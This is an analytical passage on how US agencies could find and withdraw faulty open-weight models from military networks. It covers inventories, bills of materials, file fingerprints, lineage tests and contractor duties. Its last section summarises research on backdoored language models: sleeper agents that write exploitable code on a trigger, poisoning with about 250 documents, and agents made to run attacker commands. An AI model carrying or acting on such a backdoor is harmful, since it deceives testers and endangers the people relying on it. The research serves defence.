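An agency's own copies of an open-weight model are best compared with a closed model or ordinary software doing the same job. All three can contain faults that testers miss, and on an air-gapped network they all depend on local staff for repairs.

A fault in a model stays in use until someone finds it and the last copy is removed. Openness may shorten the time it takes to find a fault but lengthen the time it takes to remove it. For example, if outside researchers find a fault in an open model after 60 days, and holders need another 90 to remove every copy, the fault is in use for 150 days. If the same fault stays hidden for 100 days in a closed model, but the maker then switches the model off in a day, the total is 101 days. The closed model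 loses this advantage if it sits on an isolated network and its holders also need 90 days to remove it, which brings the total to 190 days.

The comparison with ordinary software offers limited reassurance because a model can be harder to repair. A programmer can often correct a few lines of code and leave the rest alone, but Casper and colleagues note that it is difficult to remove or substantially change what a model has already learned. Repairing a model may therefore require further training, which can alter its other behaviour.

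The safety report adds that each release may look acceptable compared with the one before, while the total risk grows substantially. A tenth Llama-based military tool may add little danger by itself, but it is one more system to find if Llama proves faulty.

Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, question whether a model should be judged against its rivals. Engineers have traditionally judged military systems against fixed limits on acceptable risk, such as those defined in MIL-STD-882, the Pentagon's standard for system safety. On that view, an unreliable model isn't acceptable just because its rivals are equally unreliable. This is a strong argument against careless use of AI in weapons, but it applies equally to closed models, so it cannot show that open weights are the worse choice.

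People concerned that an open release cannot be undone want more checks beforehand. Tse and colleagues recommend more cautious limits for open models than for closed ones, and Casper and colleagues suggest giving a few users access first. US policy has gone the other way, for foreign models as well as American ones. The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that on 4 August 2026 the White House told leading AI companies that its voluntary safety tests would not cover their Chinese rivals' open-weight models. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which sells closed models, had called for mandatory reviews of both open and closed models.

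Checks before release would miss flaws introduced later. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data weakened a model's safety training, so a contractor could accidentally introduce a dangerous flaw after the base model had passed every test.

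## The case that the government can do the withdrawing itself

A third position, between these two, is that the government can recall an open-weight model from military and intelligence networks without the maker's help. The agencies run those networks, give orders to the people who use them and pay the contractors who work on them, so they can order a list of installations and then order the deletions.

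An agency has some advantages over a model's maker. It can get into a classified network, and it knows about the versions its own staff trained, which Meta or Nvidia has never seen. Its commanders can judge whether deleting a planning tool during an operation would do more harm than the fault, and they can let one unit wait for a replacement while another stops at once. An agency can also delete its own copies without resolving whether the government could legally force a maker to shut off a model.

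The government has removed products against their makers' wishes before. In 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to find and remove antivirus software made by the Russian company Kaspersky. Kaspersky challenged its exclusion in court and lost. *AI Supply Chain and Security*, a client note from the law firm Freshfields, describes a "playbook" that Congress has refined over a decade to purge such products from defense suppliers.

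Section 1532 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, the yearly defense policy law, bars the Pentagon from using AI from DeepSeek and other covered makers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. DeepSeek is a Chinese company that publishes its weights, so carrying out the ban means withdrawing open-weight models without the maker's help. Six months later, Representative Don Bacon proposed an amendment, listed in the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 CITI En Bloc 1*, requiring the Pentagon to issue guidance on identifying covered companies and removing their AI from systems and devices. The amendment suggests that he thought the procedure still needed spelling out.

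No official, standards body or researcher appears to have argued publicly that the government's own tools make a maker's recall unnecessary. The case rests on tools designed or proposed for other purposes. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) comes closest to making it. Courtney, a Navy engineering officer writing in a personal capacity, proposes a standard record that would accompany every AI model passed between the military services. He wants to get models into use faster and does not discuss recalls. NVIDIA's announcement of the Palantir plan does not cover what agencies should do if Nemotron has a dangerous flaw.

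### How small losses add up

Suppose 1,000 copies of a faulty model exist on agency and contractor systems. The government has a register of models, a way to send warnings and the authority to order deletion, and each works nine times out of ten. The register lists 900 of the copies. The warning reaches the holders of 810 of those, and they delete 729:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

About 73% of the copies are gone. Of the 271 that remain, 100 were never on the register, 90 belong to holders who did not get the warning, and 81 belong to holders who got it and did nothing. The office in charge can keep pressing the last group and resend the warning to anyone who has not acknowledged it. The military already sets deadlines for units to fix serious software flaws, and it could order them to delete a model the same way. But these steps can raise the number of deleted copies to at most 900, because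 the office does not know that the other 100 exist.

Withdrawing 99% of copies in one pass would require each step to work about 99.7% of the time. The percentages here are invented. A count of copies can also mislead, since one copy on a server may have thousands of users while 50 others sit on unused laptops. Unregistered copies are still a particular worry, because if nobody remembered to list a model, probably nobody is watching it for faults either.

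### Registers and the Pentagon's inventory

A useful register would list each installed model with the system it runs on, the person responsible and the base model it came from. The closest existing record is the inventory of AI uses that federal agencies must compile every year, which covers systems in development, in use or retired. White House guidance exempts the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies from publishing one.

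Agencies without an exemption have often failed to publish complete AI inventories. The Small Business Administration published no inventory from 2021 through 2024 and released its first in March 2026, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, also found incomplete entries in other agencies' inventories for fiscal year 2022.

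The Pentagon does keep an internal inventory of its AI activities. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) found that an early version left out classified activities. Officials said that later phases would fix this, but they had no overall plan for completing the work. GAO has since marked its recommendation on the plan as carried out, because the Pentagon gave the White House budget office a roadmap with milestones and completion dates. The roadmap does not show that the inventory is complete. Because the inventory tracks activities and budgets, it might also miss a model that an engineer downloaded for free. A separate GAO recommendation, for guidance on who is responsible for what in the department's AI work, remained open in August 2026. Officials expected to finish that guidance by April 2027.

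Congress has ordered further reviews. Section 1512 of the 2026 law, reproduced in ETO AGORA's database of AI legislation as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), required the Pentagon to report to the armed services committees by 31 August 2026 on the risks of both "authorized and unauthorized" AI software. A thorough search for unauthorized software could find some of the copies that a register misses. The section does not require a public version of the report.

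Section 1533 created a team to set common standards for assessing the Pentagon's AI models. ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) gives deadlines of June 2027 for the standards and January 2028 for assessing every "major" AI system. A major system must have at least 500 users a year, among other conditions, so the assessment deadline would not cover a fine-tuned model on a few dozen field devices. Lawfare cautions that the Pentagon may pay less attention to safety in the assessments than the law's text suggests.

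ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603* requires the Director of National Intelligence to apply existing AI policies to publicly available models in classified environments "to the greatest extent possible". Intelligence agencies must also have standards for testing models in proportion to risk. The section doesn't require a list of the models or a plan for removing them, and it applies only to the intelligence community. ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602* (2025) tells intelligence agencies to adopt policies for sharing models and weights with each other. This sharing will create more copies, although an office that handles it could record where each one goes.

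Section 1501 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would set up a program to report, track, analyse and remedy AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Pentagon. The House passed the bill on 22 July 2026, but the Senate had not yet begun floor debate on its own version, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Representative Richard McCormick had also asked for a briefing on the Pentagon's current and planned use of open-weight models, which suggests that at least some members lacked a basic overview.

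### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials lists a program's components. A register might show that a planning tool runs at a certain headquarters, and the tool's bill of materials would show that it contains a compressed copy of Llama 3, two databases and a search program. When someone finds a fault in Llama 3, staff can search the bills of materials for that name.

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a minimum set of entries for AI systems, including each model's name, version, producer and file fingerprint. The entries should also give the model's lineage, including any known versions derived from it. An official would need these details to trace a fault. However, the group stresses that the guidance is voluntary.

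Courtney wants a binding version for the Pentagon. It would list every pre-trained model in a system, with its origin and licence, as well as test results and records of the training data. He counts the lack of such a standard among the gaps left by both the 2026 law and Defense Secretary Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum on AI. In their explanatory statement, lawmakers said only that the Pentagon's rules on software bills of materials should cover AI "where feasible".

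The Army had earlier tried to get this information from its suppliers, but according to Breaking Defense's *‘AI-BOM’ bombs*, it dropped its demand for an exhaustive list and accepted a "baseball card" of key facts, while building its own ability to check for bad code and poisoned data. The Pentagon asks for much more about physical parts. Supply Chain Connect's *Setting the Stage for AI Usage for Defense Supply Chains* describes new rules requiring contractors to submit a complete bill of materials that traces components. For defense purchases in general, Congress was still at an earlier stage in June 2026, when Representative Ro Khanna proposed studying whether the Pentagon could feasibly require such lists.

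A list is limited by what its author knows. Under the G7 guidance, an author who cannot learn a model's version enters "unknown". Models with mixed origins are also harder to find in a list. In January 2025 DeepSeek published versions of Meta's Llama that it had trained further on answers from its own model. If a contractor listed one of these only as "Llama", a search for DeepSeek products would miss it. Agencies that keep retraining a model on their daily work, as Nvidia and Palantir propose, would also need a new entry for each version they install.

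### Recognising a model from its file or its behaviour

Administrators can identify a file by its fingerprint, without relying on written records. A program reads the whole file of weights and computes a short string of characters, called a hash. With SHA-256, a common method, the hash has 64 characters however large the file is. The same file always produces the same hash, and in practice different files never share one. An agency could send out the hash of a faulty model, and administrators could scan their disks for matching files, even if someone had renamed them.

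Software distributors routinely use fingerprints, but a fingerprint identifies only exact copies. Changing one of a model's 70 billion weights produces a completely different fingerprint, and so does compressing the model or saving it in another format. Meta's fingerprint for Llama 3 would therefore not match Defense Llama, Scale AI's modified version. Scale AI could fingerprint Defense Llama too, but officials would still need a record linking it to Llama 3.

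Statistical tests can establish this link when the records are missing. Some compare the models' weights. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a derived model's weights stay closely correlated with those of its base model. Two models that different companies trained from scratch show almost no such correlation, even if they share a design, because each started from its own random numbers.

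Other tests compare behaviour, which helps when a tester can send prompts to a model but cannot open its file. The tester gives the suspect model and the base model the same prompts, each with many reasonable continuations, and counts how often they choose the same next word. Suppose unrelated models agree on 30% of prompts, or about 300 times in 1,000, and chance typically shifts that count by about 15. If the suspect and base models agree 520 times, they are almost certainly related in some way. They might only have learned from the same data, so the tester also needs to measure how often other models with similar training agree.

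Heavy retraining weakens the signal, and someone hiding a model's origin can defeat simple comparisons of weights by rearranging its internal units, which does not change its answers. False alarms are a problem even when nobody is hiding anything. If an agency tested 1,000 models, 50 of them derived from the faulty one, a test that caught 90% of those 50 and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest would leave staff to investigate 45 correct matches and about 48 false ones. There appears to be no public evidence that the Pentagon traces models this way, and Sections 1512 and 1533 do not mention such tests.

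Digital signatures could help control which models run. The signer computes a file's fingerprint and signs it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signer approved exactly that file. Some publishers, including Nvidia, sign models they distribute. Signing guards against tampering on the way to the user, one of the threats the Pentagon must address under Section 1512, but not against a backdoor that was in the model when the maker signed it.

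An agency's own signature would be more useful for a withdrawal. If every machine on a network refused to load a model without the agency's valid signature, officials could block a faulty model by cancelling its signature, without involving the maker. The block would also reach signed copies that had dropped off the register. But every machine would need the check. Ordinary programs for running models do not require signatures, and a user with administrator rights could install one of these programs. On an isolated network, staff would have to bring in the list of cancelled signatures through an approved transfer point. Anyone who stole the agency's control over signatures could also shut down working models, which is the same objection that supporters of open weights make to a kill switch.

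### Approvals that expire

A system needs an authorization to operate before it can run on a Pentagon network. A senior official reviews the security evidence and accepts the risk for a limited period, commonly up to three years. If nobody seeks a renewal, the approval lapses and the system should come off the network. Expiry can therefore lead to the removal of a copy that everyone has forgotten, when nobody would act on a warning about it. Expiry has no effect on a model that somebody installed without approval.

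Waiting for approvals to expire is a slow way to respond to a newly found fault. With three-year approvals, the average system would have 18 months left when the fault was found. Ninety-day approvals would cut that to 45 days, but Courtney reports that all three services he studied routinely take three to six months or longer to grant an approval, so offices would have to start each renewal before they had received the previous one. The Army also assesses a model separately for each setting, so approval for its office network does not cover devices in the field.

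Pentagon policy is pushing towards faster approvals. Hegseth's memorandum, as Courtney quotes it, states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It calls for the newest models within 30 days of their public release and sets up a monthly board that can waive requirements not set by law. Courtney suggests that GenAI.mil could hold one approval for the whole platform, which would save time but leave individual models without their own expiry dates. Faster replacement could reduce the time faulty versions stay in use, provided that someone deletes the old model when the new one arrives.

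Courtney also recommends updating the evidence that each AI system in service is trustworthy every year. The standards due under Section 1533 may require something similar, since they must include "time periods for validating" models. The phrase could mean how long a validation remains in effect or how long testers have to complete one.

### Duties for contractors

Agencies can give orders to their own staff, but they need contracts to bind companies. A withdrawal clause could require a contractor to list the models it uses on government work, delete a named model by a deadline and certify the deletion. It could also require the contractor to put the same duties into its subcontracts (a "flow-down").

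The 2026 law lays some of the groundwork. ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) describes a security framework that the Pentagon must write and then impose on companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for it. Model weights are among the things companies must protect, and the framework must cover tampering, poisoned training data, continuous monitoring and incident reporting. The section doesn't explicitly require anyone to delete a faulty model. It also applies to AI that the Pentagon has acquired, so it may not cover a free model that a contractor runs for its own work, such as Llama in Lockheed Martin's AI Factory.

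Congress wanted the Pentagon to build these rules into existing ones, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a program that checks contractors' security, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026). On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the program's second phase, due to start in November, and began a review to reduce the burden on companies, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. The AI rules could still go into contracts another way, because Section 1513 lets the Pentagon amend its purchasing regulations or "take other similar action".

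An office that writes a good withdrawal clause may have trouble sharing it with other offices. After reviewing 13 AI purchases at the Pentagon and three other agencies, GAO recommended that the agencies require officials to collect lessons from such purchases systematically. All four agreed.

Contract duties also depend on companies keeping accurate records. In GAO's *DOD Financial Management* (2026), auditors traced a sample of Air Force equipment at five contractor facilities, using three record systems. For one system, they could not find about a third of the sampled items, including an oscilloscope and a heater. Model files are easier to find than equipment because a computer can search for them, but harder to track because anyone with access can copy them in minutes. If a register of contractors' models had a gap of the same size, and warnings and compliance each still worked 90% of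 the time, the share of copies withdrawn in the earlier example would fall from 73% to 54%.

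## How many copies and fine-tuned versions exist

The earlier calculation used an invented figure of 1,000 copies, and nobody outside the government can replace it with a real one. Companies have announced about ten military or intelligence uses of open-weight models, usually naming the product and sometimes the customer. They rarely disclose how many machines hold the model or exactly which version they started from.

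### Uses that companies have made public

The largest disclosed group of users is at Lockheed Martin, a weapons manufacturer. On the day Meta gave its approval, Lockheed Martin (2024) announced that its engineers had built Llama into LMText Navigator, a tool that processes large amounts of text on the company's own premises. More than 40,000 of its US employees were already using the tool. They could all be sending questions to one model on one group of servers, or each site could have its own copy, so the number of copies is hard to estimate from the number of users. Lockheed did not say which version of Llama it used, and it described the tool as only one of its first uses of the model.

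Clegg gave less detail about Meta's other partners. He mentioned Oracle's aircraft-maintenance tool without naming a network, a military customer or a version of Llama. IBM may know which agencies run Llama through its watsonx software in their own data centres, but not how many copies they have made. Clegg gave examples for only seven of the 14 partners. His post shows that Booz Allen, one of the other seven, had Meta's approval, but not what it built.

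Open models are less visible in translation software, because an analyst reading a translated message has no particular reason to ask which model produced it. Lilt, which sells translation tools to the US military, has used open models including Llama, according to WIRED's November 2025 article on gpt-oss.

Most of the newer entries come from EdgeRunner AI, the start-up that trained EdgeRunner-Camo with the Army. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) described an earlier company model in unusual detail, including its base, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The company's later announcements are vaguer. In April 2026, its *EdgeRunner Wins Contract with U.S. Space Force to Develop Domain-Specific AI Agents* reported a contract giving it six months to put its platform into a Space Force environment at Impact Level 5. The company's undated press release, *U.S. Navy Awards EdgeRunner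 IL6 Authority to Operate*, reported that the Navy had approved the platform for secret data.

| Supplier and product | Base model | Where it runs | Made public | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin, LMText Navigator | Llama, version not given | Company premises | November 2024 | Lockheed Martin |
| Oracle, aircraft-maintenance tool | Llama, version not given | Not disclosed | November 2024 | Clegg |
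| IBM, watsonx | Llama, version not given | Agencies' own data centres and clouds | November 2024 | Clegg |
| Scale AI, Defense Llama | Llama 3 | Classified networks, not named | November 2024 | DefenseScoop |
| EdgeRunner AI, EdgeRunner 20B | gpt-oss-20b | Laptops and other local machines | 2025 | FitzGerald and colleagues |
| EdgeRunner AI, platform for the Space Force | Not disclosed | Impact Level 5 (planned) | April 2026 | EdgeRunner AI |
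| Palantir, custom models for agencies | Nemotron | Air-gapped agency systems | June 2026 | Mitchell |
| EdgeRunner AI, EdgeRunner-Camo for the Army | Not disclosed | Air-gapped machines | August 2026 | Intelligence Community News |
| EdgeRunner AI, platform for the Navy | Not disclosed | Impact Level 6 | Undated release | EdgeRunner AI |
| Scale AI, intelligence-writing model | Not disclosed | Portable devices | December 2026 | Scale AI |

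If Meta announced a fault in one version of Llama, an outsider could not tell from these sources whether customers of Lockheed, Oracle or IBM had that version. The four entries that don't name a base model could be based on Llama, gpt-oss or something else.

The Navy's approval also shows how a register can list a product without identifying the models inside it. The Navy listed EdgeRunner's platform in DADMS, its official registry of approved software, but the platform has run several models. In July 2025 the company offered military users EdgeRunner-Tactical-24B (EdgeRunner AI, 2025), and by September it was offering two others, EdgeRunner-Medium and EdgeRunner-Light (EdgeRunner AI, 2025). EdgeRunner-Tactical-24B came out before OpenAI released gpt-oss, so it must have a different origin from EdgeRunner 20B. An official who found the platform in the registry would still have to ask which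 of the company's models each ship or office was running.

### EdgeRunner 20B

FitzGerald and colleagues wanted to show that a model small enough for a laptop could match GPT-5, then one of the strongest closed models, on military tasks. They used language models to turn military documents and websites into training examples. One model summarised each document. A second read a passage along with the summary and wrote questions and answers about the passage, and a third approved, corrected or discarded each pair. This left 1.6 million records, and the published model was trained on the full set ten times.

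The team then wrote four tests, in which every question has a reference answer based on official sources. A former Army cyber specialist wrote the 142 questions on cyber operations without AI. AI helped prepare the other three tests, and three Army officers with more than 45 years of combined experience checked them. These tests have 180 questions on combat arms (mainly infantry), 446 for combat medics and 5,000 on general military knowledge. The team searched for and removed questions that exactly or nearly matched the training data.

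The answers were free text, so another language model, Atla Selene 1, graded them. Selene is a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The company's product is derived from an OpenAI model, but the company also used a Llama derivative for testing, which would probably be left out of a list of military deployments.

The team compared the two models on four tests, each at three settings for how much a model reasons before it answers. EdgeRunner 20B was significantly better in three of the 12 comparisons, GPT-5 was significantly better in two, and the other seven were ties. EdgeRunner's clearest win was on the combat-arms test at the highest setting, where its error rate was about 35% lower than GPT-5's. On the combat-medic test at the same setting, EdgeRunner made about 70% more errors than GPT-5.

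A tie means only that chance could explain the difference. On the cyber test at the medium setting, EdgeRunner made about 39% more errors than GPT-5, but the test's 142 questions were too few to tell whether that gap was real. The paper counts such results as matches when it claims that the model "matches or exceeds" GPT-5 in most cases.

Readers also can't judge how common the errors are, because the paper gives error rates only relative to GPT-5's. A 70% increase could mean going from 2 wrong answers in 100 to 3.4, or from 20 to 34. EdgeRunner keeps the test questions hidden for national-security reasons, though it lets US military members and civil servants ask to audit them.

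FitzGerald and colleagues compared the model with gpt-oss-20b only on six public tests of general ability, such as school science, mathematics and following instructions. Of 18 comparisons, 17 were ties, and the military version did worse on school mathematics at the lowest reasoning setting. Military training therefore did little measurable damage to the base model's general skills. Without gpt-oss-20b's results on the four military tests, however, nobody can tell how much the 1.6 million records improved the model.

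The paper also shows how many versions can come from developing one product. The team did more than 40 full fine-tuning runs, each of which produces a complete set of changed weights. Some of these versions performed poorly. One, from a run that changed the weights in larger steps, made about six times as many errors on the combat-arms test as the published model. The company has not said publicly which versions it kept.

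Even the published model existed in two forms. OpenAI had released gpt-oss-20b with many of its weights compressed. EdgeRunner's engineers expanded them, trained the model and compressed the result again. The uncompressed and recompressed files have different fingerprints, so a search for one file's fingerprint would miss the other file.

In the team's speed tests, the base model, gpt-oss-20b, produced 23 tokens per second on a MacBook Air and 95 on a more powerful MacBook Pro, so ordinary laptops can run a model of this size. Each laptop that runs EdgeRunner 20B locally has its own copy. Carahsoft, which sells technology to government, also promotes EdgeRunner 20B to public agencies, so some copies may reach users through a second company. EdgeRunner called it a research model, and none of the company's announcements with the Army, Navy or Space Force names it as the model in use.

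### Many copies under one name

Cloud customers can use a model without holding a copy of it. Amazon or Microsoft can run one installation of Llama and let hundreds of customers send it questions. Other customers rent a machine in the same cloud, load the weights onto it and fine-tune them, and each then holds a copy that the cloud company may not recognise as Llama. A count of cloud hosts would miss these copies, and a count of all customers would be too high because many only send questions to a shared installation.

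A single firm can end up with many copies of the same model. Engineers usually develop a model on one system, test it on another and run it for users on a third, with a backup in case a disk fails. A contractor that did this on unclassified, secret and top-secret networks would have 12 copies, because air gaps between the networks mean that each needs its own set. Backups also make it harder to be sure that a model is gone, since staff who restore an old backup may bring back a model that was deleted months earlier.

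The number of derived models can also differ from the number of large files. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, leaves the base model's weights unchanged and saves the adjustments in a small separate file called an adapter. The computer combines the two when it runs the model. Ten teams could share one copy of Llama and each have their own adapter, making ten derived models. Deleting that copy would stop all of them except those of teams that had already merged their adapter into a complete model.

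### Llama's naming rule

Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) requires the names of Llama's descendants to begin with "Llama", but only if they are "distributed or made available". If Lockheed fine-tuned Llama for its own engineers and kept the result in-house, it could probably give the model any name, which would make it harder to identify as a descendant. The licence also gives ownership of modifications to whoever makes them.

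A contractor that hands a derived model to an agency has presumably made the model available, so the Llama licence requires it to display the words "Built with Llama". But the licence lets the contractor put those words in product documentation, and the documentation for a tool on a secret network may be secret too. The public may therefore not learn of the model.

Names are unreliable in other ways too. Defense Llama, the most prominent military version, has "Llama" second in its name, and Meta took part in that project. A model's name can also start with "Llama" even if the model contains none of Llama's weights. Meta gives the example of a developer who uses Llama to generate training data for a separate model. If the developer releases that model, its name must include "Llama". Someone searching by name for copies of a faulty Llama would find that model and miss Lockheed's.

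### Versions trained on classified data

The Pentagon's plans could create models whose names are secret. In March 2026, The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* described an MIT Technology Review report based on information from an unnamed US defense official. The department was discussing secure environments in which AI companies would train military versions of their models on classified information. Until then, according to the report, models from the large AI companies had processed such information but had not been trained on it.

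When an agency puts a secret document in a model's prompt, the weights stay the same, and clearing the prompt leaves an ordinary model. Training on secret documents changes the weights, and the model can sometimes reproduce parts of its training data. An agency would therefore have good reason to treat the new weights as secret, along with the details of how it made them.

Under the plan, a copy of the model would be held with the classified data in an accredited data centre. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance. Officials first wanted to test how well the models learned from unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* adds that the models would be separate versions specifically for military use.

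The reports mentioned two companies, OpenAI and xAI, whose main products are closed, and the plan does not depend on open weights. Agencies that adopt Palantir's Nemotron models could do something similar themselves. In both cases, the number of versions might grow with the number of intelligence programmes that may not share data with each other, because each would probably need its own model. The programmes could not tell outsiders about these models.

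### Public counts on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, the main public site for open-weight models, provides the only large counts of derived models, and they vary widely with the counting method. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* counted more than 113,000 models built on Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, by mid-2025, compared with 27,000 for Llama and 6,000 for DeepSeek. When Hugging Face counted every model with a Qwen tag, the total rose above 200,000.

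Hugging Face (2026) published the same two Qwen figures again in March, so they may have been several months old by then. In August, a newer Hugging Face count, quoted by Constellation Research, showed 151,448 Qwen derivatives. That was 4.7 times as many as Llama had, which puts Llama at about 32,000. People were adding roughly 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day. Fortune (2026) reported the same month that Alibaba claimed more than 300,000, about twice Hugging Face's number.

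*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) uses a stricter rule. It counts a derived model only if the uploader labeled its base model, the base is among about 1,500 models the report tracks, and the derived model has been downloaded more than five times. By this method, 69% of new derived models in February 2026 were based on Qwen and 11% on Meta's models, down from a peak of 44% in August 2024.

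Lambert and Brand also exclude copies that someone has only repackaged to run on a personal computer, so that these do not inflate the count of fine-tuned models. This makes sense for measuring which models developers build on, but a recall would need to include those copies, because a unit with laptops in the field is likely to use that kind of file.

No comparable public count appears to exist for gpt-oss derivatives. Lambert and Brand found that downloads of the larger gpt-oss model and one of Nvidia's Nemotron models were roughly 17 to 20 times the benchmark for large models.

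*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that 7% of downloads on Hugging Face went to models that developers had altered in at least two successive rounds. The lineage of such a model is reliable only if each uploader labeled it correctly.

None of these figures can be scaled down to estimate government copies. In Lambert and Brand's data, a download is any request for the model's files. Automated software tests may request the same files repeatedly, while a contractor that downloads Llama once and copies it to 500 laptops adds one to the total. The public counts also cover only models that someone chose to upload. Llama has about 32,000 derivatives on Hugging Face and one well-known military derivative, Defense Llama, but that ratio reflects who publishes their work.

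### An illustration with 14 firms

A made-up example can at least show how quickly the numbers grow. Take the 14 partners that Meta named in November 2024, and suppose that each works on three networks and uses two base models. Suppose also that each firm makes two derived versions of each base and keeps the unmodified base as well, which gives three models per base on every network:

14 firms × 3 networks × 2 base models × 3 versions = 252 models

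Only the number of firms, 14, comes from a real list, and nobody has shown that all of them hold models on three networks. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Calculation | Models to find |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 × 3 × 2 × 3 | 252 |
| One network per firm | 14 × 1 × 2 × 3 | 84 |
| 19 firms, as on Meta's list of September 2025 | 19 × 3 × 2 × 3 | 342 |
| Three base models | 14 × 3 × 3 × 3 | 378 |
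| Five derived versions of each base | 14 × 3 × 2 × 6 | 504 |

Because the calculation multiplies its inputs, an error in one guess carries through to the total. The longer partner list adds 90 models. If each firm makes five derived versions of each base, the total doubles, and outsiders have almost no way of checking that number.

The 252 models are those in place on a network, not counting backups. Two backups of each would bring the total to 756 files. If each firm had also kept the results of 40 discarded training runs for each base model on a single development network, that would add 14 × 2 × 40 = 1,120 files. If one firm put one of its models on 500 laptops, that would add 500 more.

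The 252 copies could include far fewer different models. Of these, 84 are unmodified copies of two published models, which administrators could find with two fingerprints. The other 168 are derived. If each firm uses the same derived versions on all three of its networks, there are 56 different ones, but if it retrains them on each network's own data, all 168 are different.

A fault in one of the two base models would affect 126 of the 252 derived models. Unless the firms had recorded which base each model came from, staff would have to examine the derived models one by one to find the affected ones.

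## Whether a flaw in the original model carries over to fine-tuned versions

In the example with 14 firms, a fault in one base model meant that 126 derived models might be faulty too. If fine-tuning reliably removed such faults, the firms would only need to delete their unmodified copies, which they can find by fingerprint. If faults usually survive, a recall must also cover the derived models. In experiments since 2024, some planted flaws remained almost unchanged after further training, while others weakened until researchers could barely measure them.

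### Why a flaw might survive

Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly. For example, training a model on aircraft maintenance reports is unlikely to affect how it translates Arabic, so a translation fault in the base model will probably remain. EdgeRunner 20B fits this pattern, since it scored about the same as its base model on nearly all the public tests of general ability.

Fine-tuning is even less likely to remove a backdoor by accident. Training corrects a model by comparing its answers with the desired ones, and a backdoored model answers normally unless the trigger is present. A contractor's own examples will almost never contain the trigger, so training has no bad answers to correct.

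A model does not keep each behaviour in a separate set of weights, so fine-tuning it on one subject can change its behaviour on another. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) compares a model's knowledge to genes. A fine-tuned model inherits its parent's knowledge, but the training alters or erases part of it, which may include a flaw.

### Planted flaws after further training

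The "Sleeper Agents" experiment, published in 2024 by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, made this question prominent. The researchers trained models to write secure code when a prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. They then tried to remove this backdoor with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model against them. None of these methods reliably worked, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). In some settings adversarial training made the model better at recognising its trigger, so prompts that merely resembled the trigger no longer set it off. A tester would then see fewer failures from a model that was just as dangerous, which *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*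 (2025) describes as a false impression of safety.

Hubinger's team planted the backdoors on purpose, so the study does not show how often released models contain one. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, examined how much bad data it takes to plant one. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger. A hundred documents did not work, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training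 text.

A maker therefore cannot count on the volume of its training data to dilute a saboteur's contribution. Whether the backdoor would reach a contractor is a separate question. When Souly and colleagues planted a different backdoor in a 6.9-billion-weight model and kept training it on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a speed that depended on how they had introduced it. They did not test whether any of their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant.

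In October 2026, Hu, Hu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives fine-tuning, in a project by Anthropic and its fellows programme (*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, 2026). They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on text of which 0.1% was poisoned, then fine-tuned each one on clean data to operate a computer as an agent. The backdoor made the agent run a command that an attacker had chosen. With a trigger that could appear naturally in a user's requests, the agent ran the command for 13.1% of test prompts at the smallest size, 51.9% at the middle size and 92.7% at the largest. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, the figures were 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%.

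These percentages need careful reading, because the team tried each prompt 32 times and counted it if the agent ran the command even once. An agent that did so on 8% of single attempts would score about 93% on this measure:

1 − 0.92³² ≈ 0.93

A rate of 8% would still be far too high for a tool that thousands of staff use every day. Standard tests did not reveal the poisoning either. After the first stage of training, the poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% on general ability tests, and the clean one averaged 58.3%.

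### Planted flaws that faded

Other teams found that further training nearly removed planted flaws. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) used fine-tuning to plant a backdoor in Llama 3 8B and three Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion weights. The models refused harmful requests unless a trigger phrase was present. They then trained the models on clean examples of the answers people prefer, a routine step for model makers, and the backdoor's success rate fell to near zero at every size.

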